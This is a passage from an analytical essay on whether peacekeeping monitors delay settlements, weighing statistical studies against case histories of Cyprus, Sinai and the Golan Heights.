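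Some of the estimates are also unstable. Both versions of the analysis estimate the chance that talks happen, yet the effects of several factors change sign from one to the other. An active military dispute makes negotiation less likely in the graded version and more likely in the strict one, and Greig and Diehl write that they are uncertain why. The estimates for peacekeepers stay negative throughout the rivalry results, which counts in their favour, but the one for mediation shrinks by more than 40 per cent. Another reason for caution is that the model behind the figure of −1.55 estimates a correlation of 0.999 between the unmeasured causes of talks and the unmeasured causes of success, when the maximum is 1. A value that close to the limit often means that the data do not allow the model to separate its two stages reliably.

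The most serious problem is that the two-stage model does not model the decision to send peacekeepers to some conflicts and not others. It corrects for the fact that talks happen only in some months. To account for where peacekeepers are sent, Greig and Diehl rely on measured differences between conflicts, such as the severity of earlier disputes and the share that ended in stalemate.

An invented example shows how misleading this kind of selection can be. Of 100 disputes, 50 are easy, with a 40 per cent chance of settling within ten years, and 50 are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. The United Nations sends peacekeepers to 4 easy disputes and 16 hard ones. If the peacekeepers have no effect, on average 16 per cent of the disputes with peacekeepers will settle, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. If they raise the chance of settlement in hard disputes from 10 to 15 per cent, the settlement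 rate with peacekeepers is 20 per cent, which is still below 27 per cent, so they appear to do harm even though they help.

Greig and Diehl anticipate a related objection, that enduring rivalries are by definition conflicts that diplomacy has failed to end. They reply that such rivalries should be hard to settle with or without peacekeepers, so studying them is more likely to hide an effect than to create one. This is a fair defence of studying rivalries, but it doesn't address the possibility that the ten rivalries that received peacekeepers may have been harder to settle than the others.

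Comparing months with and without peacekeepers in the same rivalry would control for lasting differences between rivalries. The data include such months, but the models pool all the rivalries, so their estimates mix comparisons within and between rivalries. Even a comparison within one rivalry could mislead, because peacekeepers tend to arrive just after a war, when the crisis that brought in mediators may already have passed.

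### Harder cases and quieter ones

*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna's 2004 study of what happens after civil wars stop, shows how much selection can distort the results. She measured how long each of 115 periods of peace lasted before the same parties went back to war. Among the 55 cases since the end of the Cold War, war resumed in 43 per cent of those without peacekeepers and 32 per cent of those with them. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

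Fortna then found that, since the Second World War, peacekeepers had gone to 78 per cent of the civil wars that ended in an informal truce, 60 per cent of those that ended in a treaty, and only 11 per cent of those that one side won. Peace tends to last longest after a clear victory, so peacekeepers were mostly absent from the easiest cases. After she adjusted for this and for other differences, such as the death toll and the length of the war, she found that in the post-Cold War period the risk of renewed war was almost 70 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present. Over the whole period from 1947 to 1999, the risk was about 30 per cent lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

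If the United Nations chooses conflicts between states the same way it chooses civil wars, Greig and Diehl's estimates exaggerate the harm peacekeepers do. Fortna studied only civil wars, so her findings give reason to suspect this bias but cannot be used to correct their figures. Her own adjustment is also incomplete, because the factors she measured explain less than half of the variation in where peacekeepers go, and governments may know things about a conflict that no dataset records.

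Fortna also measured a different outcome. She defines peace as the absence of war and says explicitly that she does not mean a negotiated settlement. A conflict that stays frozen for decades without fighting, such as Cyprus since 1974, is therefore a success in her data and a failure in Greig and Diehl's. The two studies are compatible, because a monitor could stop a war from resuming and also leave the parties with less reason to settle.

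The missions in Fortna's study that most resemble inspectors and other monitors are the small groups of unarmed observers. Between 1947 and 1999, the risk of renewed war was about 80 per cent lower with such observers than with no peacekeepers. The observers could not have stopped an army by force, so this finding suggests that watching and reporting alone can help keep a ceasefire. But the estimate rests on only eight cases, and war resumed in two of them.

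### More troops, fewer talks

Greig and Diehl's data come mostly from the Cold War, when missions were often unarmed and usually followed a ceasefire. The data also record only whether a mission was present, so a handful of observers counts the same as an army of 10,000. Hinkkainen Elliott, Polo and Reyes make both criticisms in *Making Peace or Preventing It?* (2020), which studies African civil wars between 1989 and 2009. They counted United Nations troops month by month and found 341 instances of open, formal talks between a government and a rebel group fighting it, but they did not measure settlements.

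United Nations troops were present in 15 of the conflicts between a government and a rebel group, and 13 of those conflicts had talks at some point. But when Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues compared individual months and allowed for other influences, such as rebel strength and the presence of a mediator, they found that larger deployments were associated with fewer talks. Greig and Diehl found a similar pattern between states, although they studied different wars over a different period and measured peacekeeping differently.

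Terrorism by rebels reversed the pattern. In the estimates for the full sample, each additional thousand troops changes the score that predicts talks by −0.336 + 0.146*A*, where *A* is the number of terrorist attacks in the previous month. More troops therefore go with a lower chance of talks when there were two attacks or fewer, and a higher chance when there were three or more. Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues estimate a 64 per cent chance of talks between Burundi's government and the rebel group Palipehutu-FNL at the actual levels of troops and terrorism, compared with 38 per cent without the troops.

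The proposed explanation is that peacekeepers restrain the two sides unequally. International attention makes it harder for the government to respond with repression, but the troops can do little about bombings. The deadlock becomes more damaging to the government, which then invites the rebels to talk. This fits the view that parties negotiate when waiting hurts them, but it is a poor model to copy because rebels who already used terrorism carried out more attacks when United Nations troops were present.

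Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues did more to account for selection than Greig and Diehl. They matched observations with troops to similar ones without, using battle deaths, terrorism, rebel strength and the type of war, all measured before the troops arrived. Matching reduced the sample from 2,220 monthly observations to 1,164, and more troops were still associated with fewer talks. They also used the presence of child soldiers as an *instrument*, a factor that makes the United Nations more likely to send troops but has no separate influence on talks. The results held, but the instrument is open to question, since foreign governments alarmed by child soldiers might press the parties to negotiate as well as support a mission.

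Fewer talks need not mean fewer settlements. Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues note that researchers have credited peacekeeping with shortening the time to a negotiated settlement. They object that a 2019 study of that question by Kathman and Benson treats a settlement as a single event and ignores the negotiations that led to it. That omission matters for a theory of bargaining, but a shorter time to settlement would still count against the claim that peacekeepers cause delay, however few talks there were.

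### Peacekeepers and mediators together

The effect of a mission may also depend on whether anyone is trying to mediate. In *The effectiveness of mediation and peacekeeping for ending conflict*, Clayton and Dorussen (2022) concluded that mediation is the key to halting hostilities and found no evidence that peacekeeping ends conflicts on its own. After the Cold War, however, mediation worked better alongside what they call transformative peacekeeping, meaning ambitious missions that do more than watch a ceasefire. They suggest that peacekeepers create favourable conditions for mediators and give them independent information.

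This finding supports the optimists more than anything in Greig and Diehl's results does, but the outcome is the end of fighting, not a settlement. It also concerns civil wars, where Greig and Diehl found little sign of harm. At most, it suggests that outside governments should not expect a monitor to produce diplomacy by itself.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the statistical research on whether peacekeepers reduce violence. They were impressed by the evidence that they do, and urged researchers to move on to how, when and why peacekeeping works. Their conclusion is strong evidence that monitors are useful, but it does not show that monitored parties are more willing to settle.

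| Study | Conflicts | Outcome measured | Result with peacekeepers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greig and Diehl | Rival states and civil wars | Talks and settlement | Fewer talks and probably fewer full settlements between states; little clear effect in civil wars |
| Fortna | Civil wars that had stopped | Return to war | Longer peace, especially after the Cold War |
| Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues | African civil wars | Talks | Fewer talks with more troops, except where rebels used terrorism |
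| Clayton and Dorussen | Civil wars | End of fighting | No effect alone; some missions helped mediators |
| Walter and colleagues | Review of many studies | Violence | Less violence |

### Early or late, long or short

Nearly all these results come from comparing cases with peacekeepers to cases without them. Such comparisons don't show whether a temporary monitor does better than a standing one, or whether peacekeepers should arrive early or late in a conflict.

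Greig and Diehl tested timing and found that early peacekeeping did more harm than late peacekeeping, though only to direct negotiations between rival states. They measured time by the age of the rivalry when the talks took place, not by when the mission arrived. If peacekeepers arrive in the fifth year of a rivalry and are still there in the thirtieth, talks held in the thirtieth year count as late. The result does not support the idea that a monitor does more harm the longer it stays, and if anything it suggests the opposite. But it cannot settle the question, because the test does not distinguish a new mission in an old conflict from an old mission in the same conflict.

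Fortna's estimates suggest that peace often lasted after the peacekeepers left. She coded peacekeeping in two ways, once as present only while the mission was in the country and once as present permanently after a mission had deployed, however long it stayed. In the cases after the Cold War, the estimated reduction in the risk of war was almost 70 per cent with the first method and 84 per cent with the second. Governments are more likely to withdraw a mission when the country looks safe, so these results do not show that other missions could have left just as early. They also do not show whether the departures led anyone to settle.

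Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues controlled for mission length in one of their checks, and their main results held. Differences in length therefore do not explain the link between troops, terrorism and talks, but the check did not compare otherwise similar disputes under long and short missions.

Comparing long missions with short ones would not show whether standing monitors reduce the pressure to settle, because missions often end once a dispute settles. A fair test would look at missions whose end dates the parties took seriously, and check whether settlements became more common as those dates approached. United Nations peacekeeping offers few such missions, since routine renewal probably made most of the missions in these datasets standing monitors in practice.

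## Cyprus: a three-month force that has stayed since 1964

In March 1964, the United Nations Security Council recommended stationing a peacekeeping force in Cyprus for three months. The force, UNFICYP, is still there, and the Greek and Turkish Cypriots have no settlement. Greig and Diehl's ten rivalries with peacekeepers include two that involve Cyprus, so the case cannot independently confirm their results. The history of the dispute is more useful because it shows which side refused each plan and what that side stood to gain by waiting.

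### Before and after 1974

Cyprus was a British colony until 1960. The Greek Cypriot majority wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition. Mirbagheri's *The United Nations and the Cyprus Problem* explains that the independence agreements ruled out both and gave the new republic a constitution under which the two communities shared power. Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom became its guarantors. Novosseloff's *Assessing the Effectiveness of the United Nations Peacekeeping Force in Cyprus (UNFICYP)* (2021) states that no other country has guarantors with a right to intervene and to keep troops on its territory permanently.

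Power-sharing lasted three years. Fighting broke out after President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen amendments to the constitution, and the Turkish Cypriots withdrew from the government. The Security Council feared a war between Greece and Turkey, both NATO members. Resolution 186 of 4 March 1964 authorised the force and provided for a separate mediator. Seven countries sent about 6,100 people, who were to prevent further fighting, help restore law and order, and contribute to a return to "normal conditions", a term whose meaning the two sides have never agreed on.

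The mediator, the former Ecuadorian president Galo Plaza, reported a year later. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots rejected his report, complaining that he had acted as an arbiter. The United Nations then turned instead to the Secretary-General's "good offices". Mirbagheri describes this as passive mediation, in which the Secretary-General helps the parties talk but mostly leaves the terms to them.

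In July 1974, Greece's military government staged a coup against Makarios, and Turkey invaded. The peacekeepers could protect some civilians but not stop the war. Turkish forces took more than a third of the island, Greek Cypriots fled south, and most of the Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. In 1983, the Turkish Cypriots declared a Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus (TRNC), which only Turkey recognises. Other governments recognise the Greek Cypriot-run Republic of Cyprus as the government of the whole island.

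Since the invasion, UNFICYP has patrolled a buffer zone between the two ceasefire lines. The United Nations (2026) reported that it had 759 soldiers and 62 police officers in June 2026. Britain, Argentina and Slovakia supplied nearly all the soldiers. The budget for the year to June 2026 was $57.3 million. The Republic of Cyprus, a party to the dispute, volunteered $19.9 million of this, and Greece, a guarantor, volunteered $6.5 million. Together they cover 46 per cent of the cost, and the other members of the United Nations are supposed to pay the rest.

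In the six months to the end of May, the peacekeepers recorded 166 military violations, 120 by Turkish forces and 46 by the Republic's National Guard. Nearly half of the violations involved military construction. Much of the peacekeepers' other work resembles local policing. They held 154 meetings with farmers and community leaders, partly because farming close to the ceasefire lines keeps causing trouble, and recorded 33 incidents of illegal hunting. They also deliver supplies to Greek Cypriots who live in the north.

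### Who refused, and when

For decades, one side or the other rejected every plan. In the early 1990s, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali criticised the Turkish Cypriot leadership for its part in the failure of his proposals. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's 2004 plan, the most ambitious, would have reunited the island as a federation of two states. Mirbagheri records that around 64 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted for it in the referendums that followed, but around 75 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted against it after their president, Tassos Papadopoulos, urged them on television to reject it.

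The Republic of Cyprus was due to join the European Union a week later, whatever the result. The vote therefore had a deadline that everybody believed in, but Turkish Cypriots had much more to lose by missing it. Greek Cypriots would get the benefits of membership in any case, while most of those benefits would reach the north only if both communities voted yes.

Three days before the referendums, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have replaced UNFICYP with a mission to oversee the settlement. Greek Cypriots who doubted that Turkey would keep its commitments had to vote without that guarantee. The guarantee might have won over some of them, but Greek Cypriots rejected the plan by three to one.

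In 2017 the two communities and the three guarantors met at Crans-Montana. The present Greek Cypriot leader, Nikos Christodoulides, says the negotiations had by then produced convergences on every chapter. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his Mission of Good Offices in Cyprus* (2026) annexes his account and that of his Turkish Cypriot counterpart, Tufan Erhürman. Security was among the hardest questions, especially whether all Turkish troops would leave and whether the guarantors would keep their right to intervene. The conference collapsed, and each side blames the other. In July 2026 the two sides had still not agreed on the conditions for resuming formal negotiations, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

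Secretary-General António Guterres brought the two sides and the guarantors together informally in Geneva and New York in 2025, and the two leaders began to meet much more often after Erhürman took office that October. On 9 November 2026 they agreed to open two more crossing points between north and south but set no date, as iefimerida's *Κύπρος* (2026) reported. The United Nations envoy said the leaders were further apart than she had hoped on how to restart formal negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus pitches new proposal to ‘change dynamics’ of talks*. Another meeting later that month achieved little. Guterres then called both leaders to New York for 10 December, three weeks before the end of his term, according to HuffPost's *Τριμερή συνάντηση για το Κυπριακό συγκαλεί ο Γ.Γ του ΟΗΕ* (2026).

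Guterres's departure has become a deadline. Christodoulides told reporters that his only goal was to resume negotiations before Guterres left, and Erhürman wrote that Guterres would launch a new initiative by then if he believed the two sides were serious. Erhürman also wants a time limit on any new negotiations. He wants an assurance that the Turkish Cypriots will not return to the present status quo if the Greek Cypriots walk away, which in effect means asking for the Greek Cypriots to lose something if the talks fail.

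UNFICYP's mandate expires on 31 January 2027, a month after Guterres's term, but the leaders have little reason to treat that as a deadline, because the Security Council has renewed the mandate for more than sixty years. It has also lengthened the renewal period, from six months in 2021 to a year. In the latest renewal, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2815 (2026)* (2026), members described the status quo as "unsustainable" but extended the mission for another year. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Cyprus Mail's *UN Security Council renews Unficyp’s mandate* (2026) reports that Council members argued over how to divide the blame for violations in the buffer zone, but they left the force's core tasks unchanged.

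### The comfortable conflict

In a report for the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, Novosseloff concludes that UNFICYP's success in keeping the island stable has hampered the search for a settlement. People who know the dispute have called it a "comfortable conflict" and, since 1996, a conflict without casualties. In an article for Global Observatory, Novosseloff adds that both sides have come to see the status quo as normal and any change as a risk.

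The calm affects outsiders too. Novosseloff writes that the Security Council spends little time on Cyprus and that its permanent members avoid bold initiatives because they have strategic interests in the region and fear upsetting the status quo. In 2010, Mirbagheri thought the force might have made world leaders complacent and the two sides more willing to hold out for their ideal terms.

He adds that the temptation to wait seems to have been strongest among Turkish Cypriots under their long-serving leader Rauf Denktash, and among Greek Cypriots after they joined the European Union in 2004, except under President Christofias. UNFICYP was on the island in both periods, so its presence cannot explain why one side was more reluctant in the first and the other in the second. It may help explain why the more reluctant side in each period could refuse a settlement with so few consequences.

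Novosseloff relied partly on remote interviews and focus groups that included academics and leaders of local organisations. Their views are good evidence that informed people believe the force has made the deadlock easier to live with, but weaker evidence of how the talks would have gone without it. Many also blamed the way the talks work. The leaders negotiate with little public involvement, the talks have no end date, and nothing counts as agreed until everything is agreed. Novosseloff's recommendations include setting deadlines and benchmarks for the negotiations and merging the Secretary-General's mediation office into the force. She would thus keep the force in place and seek pressure to settle by other means.

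### Two views of the same force

The Greek Cypriots are the force's main supporters. After the renewal in January 2026, the Republic's foreign ministry called its presence essential "as long as the Turkish occupation continues", according to Cyprus Mail's *Nicosia welcomes renewal of Unficyp mandate* (2026). On this view, the continued presence of Turkey's army explains why the force has stayed so long. Novosseloff adds that Greek Cypriots also support the force because they find the status quo reassuring and believe that a place on the Security Council's agenda keeps Turkey from going too far.

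The Turkish Cypriots object to the terms on which the force operates. In its resolution, the Council recorded only the Government of Cyprus's agreement on the need to keep the force. The TRNC Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) called renewing the mandate without Turkish Cypriot consent "a serious mistake". Turkey supported the objection in *Regarding UN Security Council Resolution No. 2815 (2026)* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), as it had after the previous year's renewal. According to Novosseloff, Turkish Cypriots mainly see the force as part of a status quo they want to change, and they regard its funding from Cyprus and Greece as a sign of bias.

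The Turkish Cypriot side also wants the United Nations to sign an agreement with it on the legal status of the force. Christodoulides, citing Resolution 186, replies that the United Nations signs such agreements only with the member states that host its missions, here the Republic. An agreement with the north would bring the north closer to recognition, while each renewal without one reaffirms that the Republic is the island's only government. The aquifer example would be similar if the hydrologists needed only Lowland's permission to inspect wells on both sides of the border. A monitor can therefore become part of the underlying dispute even if it reports every violation fairly.

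### Other reasons for the deadlock

Turkey had around 40,000 troops in Cyprus in 2010, according to Mirbagheri. An army of that size makes a Greek Cypriot attack on the north almost hopeless, with or without the 821 peacekeepers and police officers patrolling the land in between. In its first ten years, UNFICYP failed to prevent renewed fighting in 1967 and the war of 1974. The island is much quieter now, even though the force is much smaller. The main difference is that the two communities have lived apart since 1974, with a large army protecting one of them. The comfort that critics attribute to the peacekeepers may come more from partition and the Turkish army.

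The Turkish troops also create a commitment problem. Turkish Cypriots date the conflict to the violence of 1963 and 1964, while Greek Cypriots date it to the invasion of 1974. If the troops leave, Turkish Cypriots have to trust that they will not be attacked again, and if the troops stay, Greek Cypriots have to trust that the troops will not advance. A small monitoring force could report an attack or an advance but could not prevent either.

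Because Cyprus has foreign guarantors, a settlement needs agreement abroad as well as on the island. Mirbagheri argues that Resolution 186 recognised both the internal and external sides of the problem, but that the United Nations then relied mainly on talks between the two communities, which deal only with the internal side. Foreign support alone is not enough either. In 2004 Greek Cypriot voters rejected the Annan Plan, even though it appeared to have the backing of every important foreign government.

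Accession to the European Union fits the timing better than the force does. Once the Republic was a member, Greek Cypriots had the benefits of membership without having to share power, and their government had a say in Turkey's application to join. In the model described earlier, accession gave them more to gain by waiting. The threat of UNFICYP's departure would have made them settle only if it outweighed that gain and any losses they expected from the settlement itself.

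Recognition also makes the deadlock harder on the Turkish Cypriots than on the Greek Cypriots. The Republic represents Cyprus abroad, while the Turkish Cypriots complain of isolation even in youth sport. Erhürman writes that friendly matches between under-14 teams fell through because the Greek Cypriot side feared fines from international sports federations. He also accuses Greek Cypriot officials of holding back the joint committees on practical matters such as health and trade because they worry that cooperation might imply recognition.

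Both sides can also hope that time will improve their position. Christodoulides complains that people in the north are exploiting property belonging to displaced Greek Cypriots, which makes a return harder to arrange. Erhürman quotes Christodoulides as saying that a vote at the Council of Europe on displaced people's property would "contribute decisively to the Greek Cypriots' negotiating power". A government that expects foreign institutions to strengthen its negotiating position has a reason to wait even without peacekeepers on the island.

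### If the force had left

Mirbagheri believes withdrawing UNFICYP would probably make matters worse, because it would expose the militarily weaker party to the demands of the stronger one. With Turkey's army in the north, the weaker party is the Greek Cypriots, so most of the pressure would fall on the side that rejected the Annan Plan. The Greek Cypriots might offer more, but Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots could then demand more, perhaps even recognition of the partition. The Republic could also look for protection elsewhere. Erhürman already complains that it is expanding its military partnerships with other countries.

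Withdrawing the force might not lead to war. The two armies have installed about a hundred cameras and sensors on towers along the buffer zone, so each could still watch the other. The Greek Cypriots would also still have good reason not to attack a much stronger army. The greater danger is that a small quarrel would grow.

The most recent example is from the plateau near Pyla, a buffer-zone village where both communities live. In February 2026, according to the United Nations, Turkish Cypriot police began restricting civilians' access to part of the plateau, which the authorities in the north claim. On 15 April, Turkish forces assembled 15 armoured vehicles on the ceasefire line. UNFICYP increased its patrols and kept a permanent presence there while its officials negotiated with both sides. By June the plateau was calm, though the police had not left. Without peacekeepers, the Republic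 would have had to choose between sending its own soldiers and giving up the land.

The events of 1974 also make it hard to believe that more pain would have brought an earlier settlement. The invasion drove a large part of the Greek Cypriot population from their homes, yet half a century later there is still no agreement. Luttwak might reply that the ceasefire came too soon, before either side had won. But Turkey was winning, so a longer war would probably have meant more displacement and perhaps the conquest of the whole island.

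Cyprus therefore supports only a limited form of the claim that monitors prolong disputes. UNFICYP has probably made it easier for both sides to refuse a settlement, but accession, recognition and the Turkish army do more to explain who refused and when. The case gives little support to the claim that Cypriots would have been better off without the force. Deadlock has harmed them in other ways. Displaced families have waited more than fifty years for an agreement on their property, mines may remain at 29 sites, and 926 of the 2,002 people on the official list of the missing are still unidentified. Withdrawing the peacekeepers would repair none of this harm, although a settlement could do much to repair it.

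## Sinai and the Golan Heights: similar monitors, different outcomes

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria together attacked Israel in territories it had captured in 1967, Egypt across the Suez Canal in Sinai and Syria on the Golan Heights. By the following June, American mediators had negotiated a disengagement agreement on each front, and the United Nations had put a force with a six-month mandate between the armies on each. According to UN Peacekeeping, about 1,050 troops, including the Austrian and Peruvian contingents, moved from the Sinai force to the Golan in 1974 to start the mission there. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, but Syria and Israel have never signed one.

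Comparing the two fronts can show whether a monitor of this kind is enough to prevent a settlement, but not how either dispute would have gone without monitors, since both had them. Sinai also allows a second comparison, because three forces have served there under different rules about when they would leave.

### A force that Egypt could send home

The first United Nations Emergency Force, UNEF I, came to Sinai after Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956. The General Assembly created it to supervise the invaders' withdrawal and then stand between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. It had 6,073 soldiers at its peak and brought relative quiet to the border, according to UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024). It had no end date, but was stationed entirely on Egyptian territory and could stay only as long as Egypt agreed.

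Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967. Secretary-General U Thant had warned, in a message quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, that he would respond to a formal request by withdrawing all the troops from Gaza and Sinai. He gave the order on 18 May. In a report reproduced in the United Nations' *Documents A/6730 and Add.1-3*, he told the General Assembly that the withdrawal might have "grave implications for peace". The Six-Day War began 18 days after his order.

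U Thant later defended the decision to withdraw the peacekeepers in a statement included in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*. He argued that Egypt had already moved its troops up to the line, leaving the peacekeepers no buffer to hold. On his account, their departure was partly a result of the crisis and not only a cause of the war.

UNEF I's record up to 1967 fits the pessimists' description well, with ten fairly quiet years and no settlement. But Egypt and Israel had not settled during the seven years of armistice before it either. The force's departure also shows a limit of the model described earlier, which assumes that a settlement is available. None was in May 1967, and removing the monitor made the deadlock more dangerous without giving either government a way to end it.

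### Short renewals in Sinai

The Security Council created the second force, UNEF II, on 25 October 1973, after Israeli troops had crossed the canal and trapped an Egyptian army on the east bank. Any matter that might affect the force's continued functioning now had to go to the Council, so a Secretary-General could no longer end the mission alone at the host's request. The Secretary-General still consulted both parties before each renewal, which gave Egypt some leverage.

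UNEF II helped Egypt and Israel carry out one partial withdrawal while they argued about the next. Under the first disengagement agreement, signed in January 1974, Israel withdrew from the canal in phases. At each phase its troops handed an area to UNEF II, which held it for a few hours before passing it to the Egyptians. The peacekeepers then guarded the zone between the armies, and observers inspected the areas on either side where the agreement limited troops and weapons. After a second agreement in September 1975, UNEF II supervised the transfer of oilfields to Egypt.

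Both sides readily accepted a six-month renewal after the first agreement. By April 1975, talks on the second had deadlocked, and Egypt refused to extend the mandate for more than three months. In July it agreed to another three months only after a special appeal from the Security Council. Egypt and Israel initialled the second agreement on 1 September, and both then asked for a full-year renewal.

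Egypt's tactic put pressure on Israel, which was more comfortable with the status quo because it held the land. The threat was believable because Egypt had sent a United Nations force home eight years earlier and war had followed. In Cyprus, by contrast, the Turkish Cypriots object to the terms of the mandate but cannot block its renewal.

It is hard to say how much the short renewals achieved. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, was mediating between the two governments throughout. After his efforts failed in March, President Ford announced a reassessment of American policy in the Middle East and held back new arms deals with Israel. The United States also offered to run early-warning stations in the Sinai passes. Any of these may have influenced Israel more than the risk that UNEF II would leave. UN Peacekeeping adds that the length of each renewal reflected the state of the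 negotiations. Short mandates were therefore partly a result of the deadlock, and anyone who compared mandate lengths with progress in the talks could easily mistake the effect for the cause.

The larger breakthrough came without a short mandate. President Sadat of Egypt flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and signed the Camp David accords with Israel in September 1978, both during UNEF II's third one-year term. That term was about to expire when he signed, but the Soviet Union, not Egypt, objected to another full year. The Soviet Union opposed the accords.

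### Peacekeepers at the time of Camp David

In *Peacekeeping*, an article for a Yale journal, Greig and Diehl write that the Camp David accords "took place in the absence of peacekeeping forces" and that peacekeepers returned only once a settlement was in place. United Nations records contradict this. UN Peacekeeping's *Second United Nations Emergency Force* (2003) shows that UNEF II operated continuously from October 1973 to July 1979. The force had 4,174 soldiers after Senegal's contingent left in 1976 and stayed at about that strength for the next three years. Peacekeepers were therefore in Sinai both when the leaders met at Camp David and when Egypt and Israel signed the treaty in March 1979.

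Greig and Diehl offer Camp David as an example of mediation succeeding without peacekeepers, and the Syrian–Israeli talks as an example of mediation failing with them. Both fronts had peacekeepers, so the contrast does not support their argument. Sinai is a counterexample to the strong version of that argument, which holds that a monitor who arrives before a settlement prevents one. By the time of Camp David, UNEF II had been in Sinai for almost five years and had kept the ceasefire.

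One counterexample does not refute the statistical tendency that Greig and Diehl found, and an error in an article for general readers does not prove that their data contain the same error. If the data do contain it, Greig and Diehl misclassified one of the best-known settlements of the period, which could noticeably change the estimates because the study has only ten monitored rivalries.

The dates do not prove that UNEF II helped, either. Optimists can argue that the handovers let each side see the other keep its promises under supervision. Pessimists can reply that Sadat might have sought a settlement sooner if the front had been less quiet. His reasons for seeking one were largely unrelated to the monitoring. Egypt's economy was weak, and cuts to food subsidies had set off riots in January 1977. Peacekeepers could reduce the risk of another war, but they could not fund food subsidies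 or return the rest of Sinai, so the deadlock still hurt Egypt even while the ceasefire held.

### A monitor that neither side can dismiss

Egypt and Israel wanted UNEF II to stay and supervise the treaty. The Soviet Union, the Palestine Liberation Organization and many Arab states opposed the treaty, and the Security Council let the mandate lapse on 24 July 1979. The force left after the two countries had signed the treaty, so its departure cannot show how losing a monitor affects the pressure to settle.

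The treaty survived for almost three years with no United Nations force in Sinai, although American civilians did some of the inspecting. Israel was returning Sinai in stages and would not hand over the last of it until April 1982, so Egypt had a strong reason to keep to the treaty in the meantime. This makes the treaty's survival weaker evidence of trust.

In an annex to the treaty, the United States had promised to organise a replacement if the United Nations could not provide a force. Egypt and Israel therefore set up the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in a protocol of August 1981. It began work on 25 April 1982, the day Israel completed its withdrawal. Its soldiers and civilian observers run checkpoints, patrol, and verify compliance with limits on troops and weapons in three zones of Sinai and a narrow strip of Israel. They also monitor freedom of navigation through the Strait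 of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israel in May 1967.

The MFO has no expiry date. In Article IV of the treaty, Egypt and Israel promised not to ask for the UN peacekeepers' withdrawal. Unless both agreed otherwise, only the Security Council could remove them, with all five permanent members in favour. The 1981 protocol applied these provisions to the MFO. Egypt thus gave up the power it had used to end UNEF I and to pressure Israel in 1975. The arrangement fits the argument that a promised monitor can make a settlement safe enough to sign, though the treaty's negotiators already had a force in place and expected it to serve as the monitor.

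Egypt and Israel had already agreed on almost all of their border when the MFO arrived, so its open-ended presence could not have led them to delay that decision. They sent the one remaining dispute, over a small strip of coast at Taba, to arbitrators, who ruled for Egypt in 1988. Israel handed over the strip in 1989, while the MFO was in place.

Whether Egypt and Israel still need the MFO depends on how likely either is to break the treaty and how quickly the other would find out. When Egypt wanted to send more troops into Sinai than the treaty allowed, to fight insurgents, it obtained Israel's consent. This suggests that the two governments can now handle some compliance questions directly. But the force is still in place, so we don't know whether the treaty would hold without it.

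### Half a century of six-month renewals

The Golan front became increasingly unstable from March 1974, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *United Nations*. American mediation produced a disengagement agreement, and on 31 May the Security Council created the United Nations Disengagement Observer Force (UNDOF). It supervises a buffer zone, called the area of separation, and a strip on either side where Israel and Syria may keep only limited forces. The Council has renewed UNDOF's mandate about a hundred times, usually for six months, so it is a standing monitor even though each mandate is short.

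Syria also tried to use renewal as leverage, seeking a Council debate on the wider Middle East dispute, including the Palestinian question, in return for its consent to extend UNDOF. In November 1975, two months after the second Sinai agreement, the Council passed Resolution 381, which extended UNDOF for six months and promised the debate. The same tactic had helped Egypt get closer to recovering land, but Syria gained only the debate.

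Serious talks began after the Madrid conference of 1991. In 1993, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin told the Americans that Israel might withdraw from the whole Golan if Syria met its demands on security and normal relations. His successors continued the negotiations, which came close to agreement in early 2000 but then failed, partly over a narrow strip of land along the Sea of Galilee. Turkey mediated indirect talks in 2008, and an American attempt at mediation ended when Syria's uprising began in 2011.

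UNDOF was present throughout the talks between Israel and Syria, so it did not prevent them from negotiating seriously. It may still have made failure easier to accept, because Israelis who opposed a withdrawal could point out that the Golan was already one of the country's quietest frontiers. In 2000, however, political deadlines mattered much more than UNDOF's renewal dates. President Clinton was in his last year in office, Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, was ill, and the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, had promised to put any treaty to a referendum.

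UNDOF pulled most of its soldiers out of the Syrian side for several years during Syria's civil war, after armed groups kidnapped peacekeepers in 2014. Neither a settlement nor a war between Syria and Israel followed. But Bashar al-Assad was fighting to keep power and was in no position to negotiate over the Golan, so this period is a poor test of how UNDOF affects the two sides' willingness to settle.

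### What separated the two fronts

| Monitor | Years | Stage of the dispute | How its duration was set | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEF I | 1956–67 | Before a settlement | No end date, but needed Egypt's consent | Egypt demanded its withdrawal, and war followed |
| UNEF II | 1973–79 | Before a settlement, then briefly after it | Terms of three months to a year | The Soviet Union opposed renewal after the treaty |
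| MFO | Since 1982 | After a settlement | No end date, and neither party can end it alone | Still in place |
| UNDOF | Since 1974 | Before a settlement | Six-month terms, routinely renewed | Still in place |

The mandates of UNEF II and UNDOF were too similar to explain why only one dispute was settled. The territory explains more of the difference. Sinai is a desert about 200 kilometres across, so Israel could give back part of it, see what happened and still keep a wide buffer. The occupied Golan is at most about 25 kilometres wide and overlooks northern Israel. Almost any withdrawal would have meant giving up high ground or settlements, which made it hard to repeat the gradual approach that had worked with Egypt.

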